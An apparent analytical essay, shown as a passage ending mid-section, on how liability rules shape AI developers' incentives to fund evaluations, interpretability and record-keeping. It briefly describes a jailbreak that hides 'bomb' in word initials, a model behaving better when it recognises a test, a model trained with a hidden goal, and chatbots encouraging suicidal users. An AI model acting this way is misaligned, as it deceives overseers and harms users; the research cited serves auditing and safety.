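Suppose the developer in the example has to prove that it took reasonable care whenever its system causes an accident. If it has done no safety work, it has nothing to show the court and always loses. Assume its chance of losing is 50% if it funded evaluations, 70% if it funded the records package, and q if it funded interpretability.

| Project | Cost | Expected harm | Chance of losing | Expected payment to victims | Total private cost |
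|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $40m | 100% | $40m | $40m |
| Evaluation suite | $5m | $32m | 50% | $16m | $21m |
| Interpretability | $5m | $24m | q | $24m × q | $5m + $24m × q |
| Records package | $1m | $40m | 70% | $28m | $29m |

Interpretability beats the evaluation suite if q is below two-thirds. If it persuades no court, it costs the developer $29 million, the same as the records package, so it beats the records package if it has any effect in court. Under the ordinary burden of proof, it had to lower the chance of a fault finding from 80% to below about 67% to beat the records package.

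Reversing the burden of proof makes most safety work more valuable, because the developer is certain to be held liable unless it proves otherwise. The evaluation suite saves the developer $19 million a year under the reversed burden, compared with $14.2 million under the ordinary one. The records package saves $11 million under either rule.

But reversing the burden of proof doesn't by itself make interpretability more attractive to fund relative to evaluations. Under both rules, interpretability has to cut the developer's chance of losing by more than a third, from 80% to below 53% under one and from 100% to below 67% under the other. Its relative appeal increases only if courts start to give more weight to why a system failed.

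The value of records also depends on what the court presumes. If it presumed a defect instead of fault, files about the developer's process might persuade almost nobody. If the files lowered the chance of losing only to 98%, the package would cost the developer $40.2 million in total, slightly more than doing nothing.

### What the EU directive covers

The most important law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, the software it covers includes programs used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. OpenAI's argument in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product would therefore have little chance in Europe.

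Developers still have one promising argument, which is that information isn't a product under the directive. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. The court held, under the old product liability law, that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could say the same about a chatbot's advice on drains. The obvious reply is that the software itself produced the advice, and according to the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. If developers won this argument, the directive would give them little reason to study bad advice, though they would still have a reason to study AI agents that delete people's files.

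The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination, or loss of privacy. A developer therefore doesn't reduce its liability under this law by preventing an agent from defrauding people.

Noncommercial open-source software is exempt. But a company that builds a free model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, so it has a reason to test models that others developed.

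National parliaments have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into law. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Countries can't make most of the rules stricter or more lenient, but national law still determines how sure a judge must be that a fact is proven and how precisely a plaintiff must describe the documents they want. The same test report could therefore help a developer more in one country than in another.

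### Making the developer hand over its evidence

European plaintiffs have traditionally had much less access to a company's documents than American plaintiffs get through discovery. Article 9 of the directive gives them more access. Once a plaintiff has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them, and legal privilege still applies. The company can also ask for the plaintiff's evidence, which might include messages or medical records.

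A court can require the company to present its evidence in an easily understood form and to compile new documents from the information it holds. A developer with well-organized logs and test results can do this cheaply. Interpretability tools might help too, since a judge cannot make sense of millions of numbers from inside a model.

If the company refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This makes it riskier to hide a bad test result, at least when the plaintiff can find out the test took place. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a developer that never ran a test has no result to disclose, and Article 9 alone gives it no reason to run one.

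It does give developers a reason to keep the evidence they have. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the company responsible, and the right to compensation usually lasts ten years from the product's release. A developer might therefore have to defend a 2027 model in 2036. Without the logs and a working copy of the model, neither side could rerun the conversation to see what went wrong.

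### When a court presumes a defect or its effects

Under Article 10, the plaintiff normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A presumption can apply in several situations, including when the defendant refuses to disclose evidence.

Courts also presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product that can't log its own operation when the law says it must. This presumption raises the value of the tests and logs that regulators require, but adds little to the value of research that no regulation mentions, which probably includes most interpretability work. A company that follows every rule can still be liable, because the plaintiff can prove a defect in another way.

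A court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary or foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The software equivalent might be an AI agent that deletes all the family photos in a folder it was asked to tidy up. A wrong but plausible answer about a medicine is probably not an obvious enough malfunction to trigger the presumption. Records of the company's careful process would hardly rebut this presumption, so the developer's best investment is whatever training method prevents the malfunction.

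Once the plaintiff establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. Suppose a chatbot has a proven tendency to encourage suicidal users, and one of them attempts suicide after talking to it. The company would have to show that the chatbot made no difference. Studies of many incidents could affect whether the presumption applies, because judges decide what is typical mainly from similar cases. A shared database of chatbot failures, like the one anesthesiologists built from malpractice claims, might help developers prevent these harms and help plaintiffs win.

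The presumption most relevant to AI applies when a case is too technically difficult for the plaintiff to prove, even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The plaintiff then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the harm. The recitals list machine learning as one source of difficulty, and mention cases where the plaintiff would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the difficulty is excessive.

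How much the presumption helps depends on the normal standard of proof. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a defect caused the man's injury. A European judge who normally wants to be 90% sure would dismiss the claim, but with the presumption the company would have to rebut it. An American jury could decide in the man's favor without the presumption, because it only has to find each point more likely true than not. The presumption is much weaker than a full reversal of the burden, which the recitals expressly avoid.

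### Whether interpretability could persuade a court

A developer whose model nobody can explain is more likely to face this presumption, so it has a new reason to fund research that explains failures. Suppose an explanation would clear the developer in 30% of cases and prove a defect in the other 70%, and a plaintiff without an explanation wins 40% of the time. Under the ordinary burden of proof, the developer is better off without an explanation, which would raise its chance of losing from 40% to 70%. But if the court presumes a defect and the developer can't rebut it without an explanation, having one lowers its chance of losing from 100% to 70%.

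*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a good example of what an explanation might look like. They studied a trick in which a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. The model began to answer. By tracing which internal features influenced each word, the researchers found that the model hadn't identified the request as dangerous until it had spelled the word out. Even then it kept going, partly because it was mid-sentence, and refused only when it reached the next sentence. They checked this by changing some of the features and observing what the model wrote.

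A judge could follow that explanation, but it isn't clear which side it would help. The developer could point out that the user had disguised the request, while the plaintiff could argue that a safe model would have stopped mid-sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If interpretability worked equally often in lawsuits, and every explanation cleared the illustrative developer, the developer would still lose 75% of the time. Its total cost would be $23 million, compared with $21 million for the evaluation suite. The real gap would probably be larger, since many explanations would favor the plaintiff. Interpretability would be the better choice only if it produced a convincing defense in more than a third of cases.

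Simpler experiments may often be more persuasive. A developer could rerun the drain conversation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, to see which details led to the dangerous answer. This is closer to an evaluation than to interpretability, and a judge can follow it without understanding the model's internals.

The two kinds of research can also be combined. A plaintiff might argue that good test results prove little because the model behaved well only when it recognized a test. Anthropic examined this possibility in 2025 by suppressing internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing a test, and some kinds of misbehavior became more common. A developer that could show its model stayed safe with these patterns suppressed would have much stronger evidence than test scores alone.

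Plaintiffs may need interpretability as well. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. An injured person usually has no more access than that team, so a disclosure order that covered only emails and test reports might leave them unable to prove the defect. Developers would resist handing over weights, which are among their most valuable secrets, but a court could let an independent expert examine them on the company's computers.

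These experiments are fairly old for such a fast-moving field, and newer methods are probably better. But these methods mostly explain short answers. Explaining why an agent made one bad decision after hours of work is likely to be much harder.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11, a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defense, or the development risk defense. The court considers the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the company's staff knew, so ignoring published research does not help a developer establish this defense.

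Knowledge can exist without being accessible to others. In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the Court of Justice gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who published findings only in Chinese, in a local journal. A European manufacturer might reasonably have missed them. A rival AI lab's unpublished findings are even harder to learn about.

The defense covers defects that nobody could discover, but not known defects that nobody could fix. Everyone knows that chatbots invent facts, so a developer can't use the defense when an invented fact hurts someone, even if no fix exists. In a negligence case, the same developer might win because the plaintiff couldn't name a precaution the developer had failed to take. The directive therefore gives companies a stronger reason than negligence law does to look for fixes that don't exist yet. A developer could still argue that a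 chatbot isn't defective when it makes mistakes the public has come to expect. But a warning label won't be enough, because under the directive's recitals, listing a defective product's dangers doesn't by itself make it safe.

Most developers can update their models after release, and the models remain under their control for as long as they can. If, in 2028, someone publishes a way to detect a flaw, a developer still offering a 2027 model probably can't defend itself by citing what scientists knew in 2027. It also can't escape liability by showing that an update introduced the flaw. Both limits make monitoring and incident study more valuable. Under Article 7, a court can't treat a product as defective solely because the company later released a better version. That should reduce the fear, common among medical device makers, that a safety improvement will be treated as an admission that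 the earlier version was defective.

New research can take the defense away from the whole industry. Suppose a flaw that nobody can detect causes $6 million of harm a year at the illustrative developer and similar harm at each rival, and none of them pays for it. The developer then invents an interpretability method that reveals the flaw. If it publishes the method, every company has to either fix the flaw for $2 million a year or pay for $6 million of harm. Victims are much better off, but all the companies are worse off than when nobody could detect the flaw.

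A developer that considers only its legal bills may therefore avoid starting this research. Once it has the method, however, publishing adds little to those bills and forces its rivals to spend money too. The developer can already hardly claim that a defect was undiscoverable after its own staff discovered it, and the plaintiff may learn of the discovery through Article 9. University researchers have even less reason to hold back, since they don't pay for the harm. A single good paper from a university could remove the defense for every developer in the EU.

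The European Union lets countries keep existing laws that reject the state-of-the-art defense if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Countries can also introduce new exceptions to the defense for particular kinds of products when the public interest justifies them. If a country rejected the defense for AI, developers would have to pay even for undiscoverable defects there, and would have more reason to fund research into flaws nobody has found yet.

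Article 11 also gives component suppliers a defense. A developer that sells its model to an app maker can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. To use this defense, the developer would want records of those instructions and tests of how the model behaves without them.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to accompany the product liability directive and cover claims based on fault. A draft from the Council of the European Union described it as a set of common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in those claims. The proposal would have applied to harms that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination, wherever national law allowed victims to claim for them.

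Its main presumption was about causation. The plaintiff would first have had to prove that the company was at fault and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output, the court would then have presumed that it had. This would have solved the plaintiff's hardest problem, showing that better testing would have changed what the model did. A company that disobeyed an order to disclose evidence would also have been presumed to be at fault.

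For high-risk AI systems, the company could have avoided the presumption of causation by showing that the plaintiff had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. This would have rewarded developers unusually directly for making systems that outsiders can understand, though a developer that kept its explanations secret would have gained much less.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. Europeans defrauded by an AI agent must still rely on national law, and usually have to prove fault and causation without the help the proposal would have given.

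### Malfunctions and strict liability in American proposals

American courts have long let jurors infer carelessness from some accidents. In the classic case, decided in England in 1863, a barrel of flour had fallen from a warehouse onto a man in the street. Barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, so the man didn't have to show who had done what.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would extend this idea to AI models that behave like criminals or clearly fall short of legitimate expectations. It is gentler than the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions because jurors could infer that the developer was careless but wouldn't have to. An American developer that offered no defense might still win, while a European developer that failed to rebut the presumption would lose on that point. An American developer could also defend itself with evidence of reasonable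 care, but a European one would need evidence that the product was safe. Evaluations and good records would therefore help a developer more under the malfunction doctrine, even if they hadn't prevented the harm.

Ramakrishnan would combine the doctrine with a broader duty of care, so victims could recover for purely financial or emotional injuries when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. With both changes, the victims of the identity-stealing agent in Weil's example could get their case to a jury. Developers would then have more reason to study deception and theft by agents, which the EU directive mostly doesn't cover when the only loss is money.

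The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to make AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents determine who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. In October 2026, a White House task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and threatened unspecified consequences. This demand gives developers less reason to disclose than European law does, because European judges can presume a defect when a developer withholds evidence.

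On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That is strict liability rather than a shifted burden of proof. Evidence of care would be no defense, so the illustrative developer would go back to funding interpretability.

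Strict liability alone doesn't help a plaintiff prove causation. If an AI agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim would still have to show which agent did it and who developed it, unless the CLAIM Act also included a presumption of causation. Without that presumption, developers would have less reason to fund research that makes an agent's actions traceable, since a victim who can't identify the agent can't collect.

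Other bills would focus more on the developer's choices. Stanciuc reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This would encourage developers to evaluate those skills, because they need to know what a model can do before they can show that its limits were reasonable.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal product liability bill, would make it easier to prove that an AI system's design was defective. Plaintiffs often have to describe a reasonable alternative design, but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would give them another way to bring a claim. This second option could matter most for failures that no developer knows how to prevent, since nobody can yet describe a better design.

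## When findings become evidence against the company

A court can order a developer to hand over its test results, but only if the developer ran the tests. A company that expects bad results may therefore prefer not to test. Some companies would avoid studying their products' dangers even if nobody could sue them, since bad results scare off customers. Ramakrishnan explains that the threat of lawsuits can strengthen this reluctance.

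Suppose a developer is considering a study of whether months of daily conversation with its chatbot make some users delusional. If the study finds that they do, the family of a delusional user could use it to help prove causation and to show that the company knew of the danger. The family could also seek punitive damages if the company changed nothing after the study.

The study might help the company instead. A reassuring result is evidence of care, and so is a quick response to a worrying one. But the company has to decide whether to run the study without knowing what the result will be.

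### Whether the law rewards looking

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability gives a company the right incentive to learn about its risks as well as to take care, because information that would save society money saves the company the same amount.

Under negligence, a company's incentive to test depends on how the court treats ignorance. If the court considers only what the company actually knew, a company that never tested can meet the standard by taking ordinary care, and it gains nothing by learning more. If the court also asks whether a reasonable company would have tested, ignorance is no longer a defense and the company has a reason to test. A court could also judge the company as if it had known the danger all along. That can lead to too much testing, because an informed company that takes the right precautions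 isn't liable for the harm that still occurs, so the information is worth more to the company than to society.

All this assumes that victims can prove what hurt them. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, objects that Shavell's result for strict liability relies on plaintiffs having some other way to learn about the risk, which they often lack with toxic chemicals. A worker may develop cancer decades after handling a solvent, and nobody can tell from the tumor what caused it. To win, the worker needs studies showing that the solvent can cause that kind of cancer, and the manufacturer is often the only one likely to pay for them.

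A manufacturer that does no research can usually avoid liability because nobody else will do the research either, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance." At the time, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. A federal program had run animal cancer studies on only 308 of the 594 substances that government agencies had nominated.

Careful manufacturers also faced what Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge." Only some states recognized a state-of-the-art defense, and plaintiffs could often choose where to sue. A company whose tests fell slightly short could lose this defense and then have its own findings used against it.

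The lack of research doesn't by itself show how much liability rules contributed to it. Long-term safety studies are also expensive, and customers rarely pay more for a chemical that its maker has studied. Wagner attributes the lack of research only partly to liability rules.

### A worthwhile test that the company avoids

In a second hypothetical example, a company's product has a 20% chance of containing a hidden hazard. If the hazard exists, it has a 30% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The company can find out whether the hazard exists with a $1 million test, and can then eliminate it for $20 million. The company is strictly liable for any harm the product causes.

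Without the test, the expected harm is $6 million. With the test, the company spends $1 million and has a 20% chance of having to spend another $20 million, for an average total of $5 million. Society is therefore better off if the company tests. But suppose the victims of an untested product can prove causation only half the time.

| The company's choice | Expected cost to society | Company's cost if victims can always prove causation | Company's cost if they can prove it half the time |
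|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $6m | $6m | $3m |
| Test, and fix any hazard | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| Fix without testing | $20m | $20m | $20m |

The company saves $2 million by not testing. It would refuse even a free test, because the chance of having to pay for the fix has an expected cost of $4 million. It would test only if victims of an untested product could prove causation in more than five out of six cases.

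The company would fix the hazard if it knew about it, but it prefers not to find out. If it ran the test and found the hazard, victims could use its own report to prove causation. It would then expect to pay $30 million in damages if it did nothing, so it would choose the $20 million fix.

The company's decision to test depends heavily on the cost of the fix. If it could eliminate the hazard for less than $10 million, it would test even though half the victims couldn't prove their case. An AI developer might therefore be willing to look for problems it can solve with a simple filter, but much less willing to look for problems that would require retraining the model or withdrawing it from sale.

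The same effect can change what the illustrative developer from earlier sections does under strict liability. If victims can prove causation half the time, doing nothing costs the developer $20 million a year and the interpretability project costs it $17 million, so it funds the project. But if the research records let victims prove causation 70% of the time, the project costs $21.8 million, which is more than doing nothing. The developer then doesn't fund the project, even though it would prevent $16 million of harm a year.

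### Presuming causation when a company didn't test

Wagner's solution is to presume causation when a company hasn't done minimal testing. In the example, the company would then expect to pay $6 million if it didn't test, so it would choose to spend $5 million on testing and fixing the product. The presumption has to be fairly hard to rebut, though. If the company could rebut it a quarter of the time, it would expect to pay only $4.5 million and would again choose not to test.

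Under Wagner's proposal, the plaintiff would have to show that the company hadn't done the minimal testing, that they were exposed to the product, and that they suffered a serious harm the product might plausibly cause. The company could still win by proving the product harmless, even with tests it ran after the lawsuit began. If it had done the minimal testing beforehand, the burden of proving causation would return to the plaintiff. (Wagner would also give immunity to companies that tested thoroughly and found little risk.)

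One problem is that a company that hasn't tested a harmless product might have to pay users who got sick for other reasons. The product in the example has an 80% chance of being harmless. Wagner accepts that the presumption could work as a punishment, but defends this by arguing that basic tests are cheap and companies that skip them often escape notice. Companies would get five to ten years' warning before the rule took effect.

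A bigger problem is that the company might stop after the minimum, which for chemicals would probably be one or two short laboratory studies. Wagner concedes that a company with worrying first results might have little legal reason to continue, because courts often want studies of human illness before they accept that a chemical caused it. Similarly, an AI developer might run the required evaluations, get a worrying score and never pay for the interpretability research that could explain it. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, a later article, Wagner (2022) argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

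How much of this applies to AI depends on the harm, because Wagner's argument is about injuries that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. In the drain accident, the man's copy of the conversation is good evidence of what happened, so the developer can't avoid liability by staying ignorant and may as well look for the problem. But the effects of months of conversation on a lonely teenager's mental health are more like those of a solvent. The best evidence available might be the developer's data on millions of users, which it can choose not to study.

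### Whether strict liability or negligence makes this worse

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence and strict liability both discourage research, for different reasons. Under negligence, a finding can help prove that the company was careless. Strict liability reduces this problem because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, though evidence of it can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. But strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the company, because the company can't defend itself by showing that it took care.

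Suppose a company does nothing about a hazard, and an accident causes $100 million of harm. Without research, victims can prove causation half the time, so a strictly liable company expects to pay $50 million. A study that proves causation raises the expected payment by $50 million, to $100 million.

Under negligence, the victims also have to prove fault. If they can do so 60% of the time without the study, the company expects to pay $30 million. The study proves causation and also shows that the company knew of the hazard. If it raises the chance of a fault finding to 90%, the company expects to pay $90 million, so the study costs it $60 million. If it raises the chance only to 70%, the study costs the company $40 million. Which rule does more to discourage the study therefore depends on how much the company's knowledge influences the jury. (These figures leave out punitive damages, which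 are possible under both rules.)

One clear advantage of negligence is that a jury can treat a failure to investigate as careless in itself. A jury could also find that a developer acted unreasonably by publishing its model's weights partly to avoid keeping records of how people use the model. A strictly liable company faces no extra penalty for either choice. The threat of such findings probably encourages evaluations more than interpretability research, which plaintiffs can rarely accuse a company of neglecting. Ramakrishnan concludes that switching from negligence to strict liability probably wouldn't solve the problem, and that governments or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate their risks.

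### What lawsuits bring to light

Liability can also give the public information it wouldn't otherwise have. Jacob and Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that negligence suits do this better than strict liability suits. To decide whether a company was careless, a court has to ask whether it could have avoided the harm and how its conduct compares with that of its competitors. Under strict liability, the main question is whether the company caused the harm.

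Laser eye surgery, for example, is generally safe but can be dangerous for people with certain eye conditions. If a court finds that a clinic failed to screen a patient properly, other patients learn to choose a more careful clinic. If the court finds only that the surgery caused an injury, they might avoid the surgery altogether or learn nothing useful.

Malpractice insurance can't restore a doctor's reputation after a finding of negligence. This may explain why some doctors' organizations lobbied in the 1990s for strict liability, which doesn't require such a finding, even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes* (Fluet and Mungan, 2025) finds in a formal model that these effects on reputation weaken the case for strict liability when courts don't hold most defendants liable, as is typically the case.

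Ramakrishnan is not persuaded that plaintiffs would stop investigating if they no longer had to prove carelessness, because they would still want evidence of it to get punitive damages. In the first suits against OpenAI over suicides, for example, families alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. This argument is strongest when the harm is serious. Someone with a small claim for lost data would probably settle quickly without reading the company's emails. Ramakrishnan also thinks it may be unfair to make injured people prove more than they should have to just so the public can learn from their lawsuits.

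Under either rule, much of what plaintiffs discover never becomes public because most settlements are confidential. The company will pay extra for secrecy, and the plaintiff has little reason to refuse. Jacob and Shapira suggest that courts could release information automatically after a certain number of similar suits. For instance, if five families sued a child car seat maker over the same defect, the fifth suit could trigger the release of basic details about the other four.

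The larger problem is that lawsuits mostly reveal what a company has already written down. The more reliably they do this, the more reason the company has to avoid recording its findings, or to avoid doing the research at all. The first wave of suits against an industry may uncover the most, because the companies wrote their documents before they expected anyone else to read them. Jacob and Shapira are probably right that the public learns more from negligence suits about how a company behaved, but that is different from learning about a danger nobody has studied.

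### The studies in chemical companies' files

Some of the best evidence on how companies treat unwelcome findings comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1977, chemical companies have had to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. They don't have to search for such information, so a company that avoids doing studies has nothing to report.

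By 1991 the EPA suspected that some companies were wrongly dismissing worrying results, such as tumors in laboratory animals, instead of reporting them. Companies complained that the high penalties for late reporting discouraged them from searching old files. Under the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that agreed to search its files would pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other overdue study, with the total capped at $1 million.

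According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, 123 companies joined the program, and the agency received about 10,500 reports as a result. That is about two-thirds of the 16,063 reports of this kind it received between January 1977 and June 2005.

Companies had not necessarily hidden 10,500 serious dangers. The EPA wanted to see worrying results even if other evidence suggested that the chemical was safe, and some companies believed the agency had changed its interpretation of the law. The $1 million cap also encouraged companies to hand over studies they weren't sure they had to report. A company reached the cap with its 167th nonhuman study. Submitting more after that cost nothing and protected the company from a larger penalty if the EPA later decided they were reportable.

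The program is also better evidence that companies withheld findings than that they avoided doing research. They had run thousands of studies, or at least obtained the results, despite the risk of lawsuits, so Wagner's argument must be incomplete. Companies may need to know whether a chemical will poison their own workers, for example, and some probably do research because they want to sell safe products.

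The deal settled only the companies' penalties for late reporting and gave them no protection from lawsuits by injured people. Many companies joined anyway, which suggests that regulatory penalties had been a large part of why they hadn't reported the studies earlier. But the EPA had also warned that it would pursue companies that stayed out, so the lower penalties weren't the only reason to join.

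Some of the information seems to have been useful. The EPA says many companies responded to their findings by warning workers and customers, changing how they made or handled a chemical, or ending production. Many also began further studies. The agency doesn't say how often companies took each of these steps, or whether they did more research in later years. An AI law modeled on the program might therefore reveal old test results without leading developers to run new tests.

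### Punishing companies for weighing the risks

A company's analysis of how to respond to a danger can be even more damaging in court than the original finding. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors after a car's fuel tank caught fire in a crash and badly burned six people. The plaintiffs relied heavily on a 1973 memo in which an engineer estimated that deaths in such fires cost the company $2.40 per car. The judge later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion.

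In "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (2000), Viscusi, who had earlier studied how liability affects R&D, tested whether jurors generally react this way. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car company that had decided against a safer design. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the design with the value of the lives it would save. Mock jurors tended to punish the company more severely when it had done this analysis than when it hadn't.

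Companies that placed a higher value on human life tended to face larger punitive awards. This is perverse, because a company that values life more highly will adopt more safety measures. Viscusi attributes the larger awards to jurors using the company's figure as a starting point. If a company valued a life at $4 million, jurors might think they had to award much more than that to change its behavior.

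The participants read short summaries and decided alone, so real juries might react differently. The experiment also concerned companies that decided not to pay for the safer design, so it doesn't show that jurors would punish a company that did the same analysis and then made its product safer. Some participants may also have reasonably objected to a company deciding by itself how much other people's lives are worth.

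For AI developers, the danger probably lies more in launch decisions than in evaluations. A company that releases a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people can be fairly sure it will sometimes give harmful advice. A responsible company would estimate how often, and weigh the harm against the chatbot's benefits. But a memo predicting how many deaths the chatbot will contribute to would badly damage the company's case at trial. If executives react by not writing down such estimates, the safety team will find it harder to argue for research that would reduce those deaths.

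### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Instagram, is the best-known recent example of a company whose own research became evidence against it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies, including research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Congress held hearings, and many families, school districts and states later sued.

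In court filings that became public in November 2025, school districts alleged that Meta had ended a study in 2020 instead of publishing its results or following them up. The study, called Project Mercury, examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the filings, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet about the findings to what tobacco companies had done. Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and said it had worked for years to make its products safer for teenagers.

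In September 2025, two former Meta researchers made similar claims about virtual reality, telling a Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted or suppressed research on dangers to children who used its headsets. According to documents that whistleblowers gave to Congress, Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects after the 2021 leak and gave its lawyers a larger role. Meta called the claims a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

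Both accounts could be partly true. A company can approve many studies while steering researchers away from the questions most likely to produce damaging answers, and a count of approved studies wouldn't show whether this had happened. To find out, one would need to know which studies researchers had proposed and why the company had turned some down.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages to a young woman who said their products had harmed her mental health. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. Meta disputed both verdicts. Plaintiffs used the company's internal documents in both trials, so other companies have good reason to expect research like Meta's to end up in front of a jury.

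It is less clear that liability caused the changes the whistleblowers describe. Project Mercury ended before most of the lawsuits began, and the tighter research rules allegedly followed a leak. Embarrassment and pressure from Congress might have been enough to cause the changes. The Los Angeles verdict also suggests that a company can be found liable even if its research isn't notorious. YouTube's internal studies had attracted far less attention than Meta's, but the jury still found YouTube negligent, though it assigned YouTube 30% of the responsibility and Meta 70%.

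## Research and records commissioned for legal defense

A company can put its lawyers in charge of research instead of avoiding research that might hurt it in court. The lawyers pick questions whose answers will probably help the defense. They hire the scientists themselves, so that legal privilege may cover drafts and unfavorable results, and they publish what they want a jury to see. The research may still be correct. A company facing a false accusation needs evidence, and plaintiffs' lawyers pay experts too. But the research improves safety only if the company also uses the results to change what it sells.

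The illustrative developer shows why privilege matters. Its evaluation suite cost $5 million and, under a negligence rule, halved its chance of being found at fault. Suppose it runs the same tests but fixes none of the problems they reveal.

| What the developer does | Expected harm | Chance of being found at fault | Total private cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40m | 80% | $32m |
| Tests and fixes some problems | $32m | 40% | $17.8m |
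| Tests and fixes nothing, and the jury never learns this | $40m | 40% | $21m |
| Tests and fixes nothing, and the jury learns this | $40m | 80% | $37m |

Most of the legal benefit comes from having run the tests. Acting on the results saves only another $3.2 million, so if delaying a launch to make the fixes would cost the developer $4 million in sales, it does better to ignore the results. But if the jury learns that it ignored them, the developer is worse off than if it had never tested. It therefore wants the jury to know that it ran tests but not what it learned from them.

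### Telling defensive work from safety work

Motives are hard to prove and often mixed, so it is better to look at the work itself, for example by asking whether the result could change a decision. If executives have fixed a launch date and nobody can say what score would change it, the evaluation probably isn't there to decide whether the model is safe to release. For interpretability research, which may not affect a release for years, it makes more sense to ask whether a surprising result would change what the researchers do next.

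Safety research is also weaker evidence when it is unlikely to produce a bad result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that this model is dangerous to about 7%. If a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 19%. A jury might find the two results equally reassuring. Even the better test can mislead if it is repeated, because a dangerous model given ten independent tries would pass at least once about 97% of the time, and the developer could publish only that pass.

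Outsiders can catch such tricks if they see the methods and the failures as well as the final score. Some safety work, such as tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, has to stay out of public view, but a government institute or an independent auditor can still examine it.

The most informative check is whether the work predicts harm. If models with better scores later cause fewer injuries, the score measures something worth improving. Establishing this takes years and requires developers to match their test results with later incidents. Honest research often fails one of these checks, so a single failure proves little. Work that fails all of them is very probably documentation produced to shield the developer from liability.

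### How tobacco lawyers managed research

Much of what is known about tobacco lawyers and research comes from several thousand pages that an anonymous source sent to a California professor in 1994. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of papers about these and other documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco (BAT).

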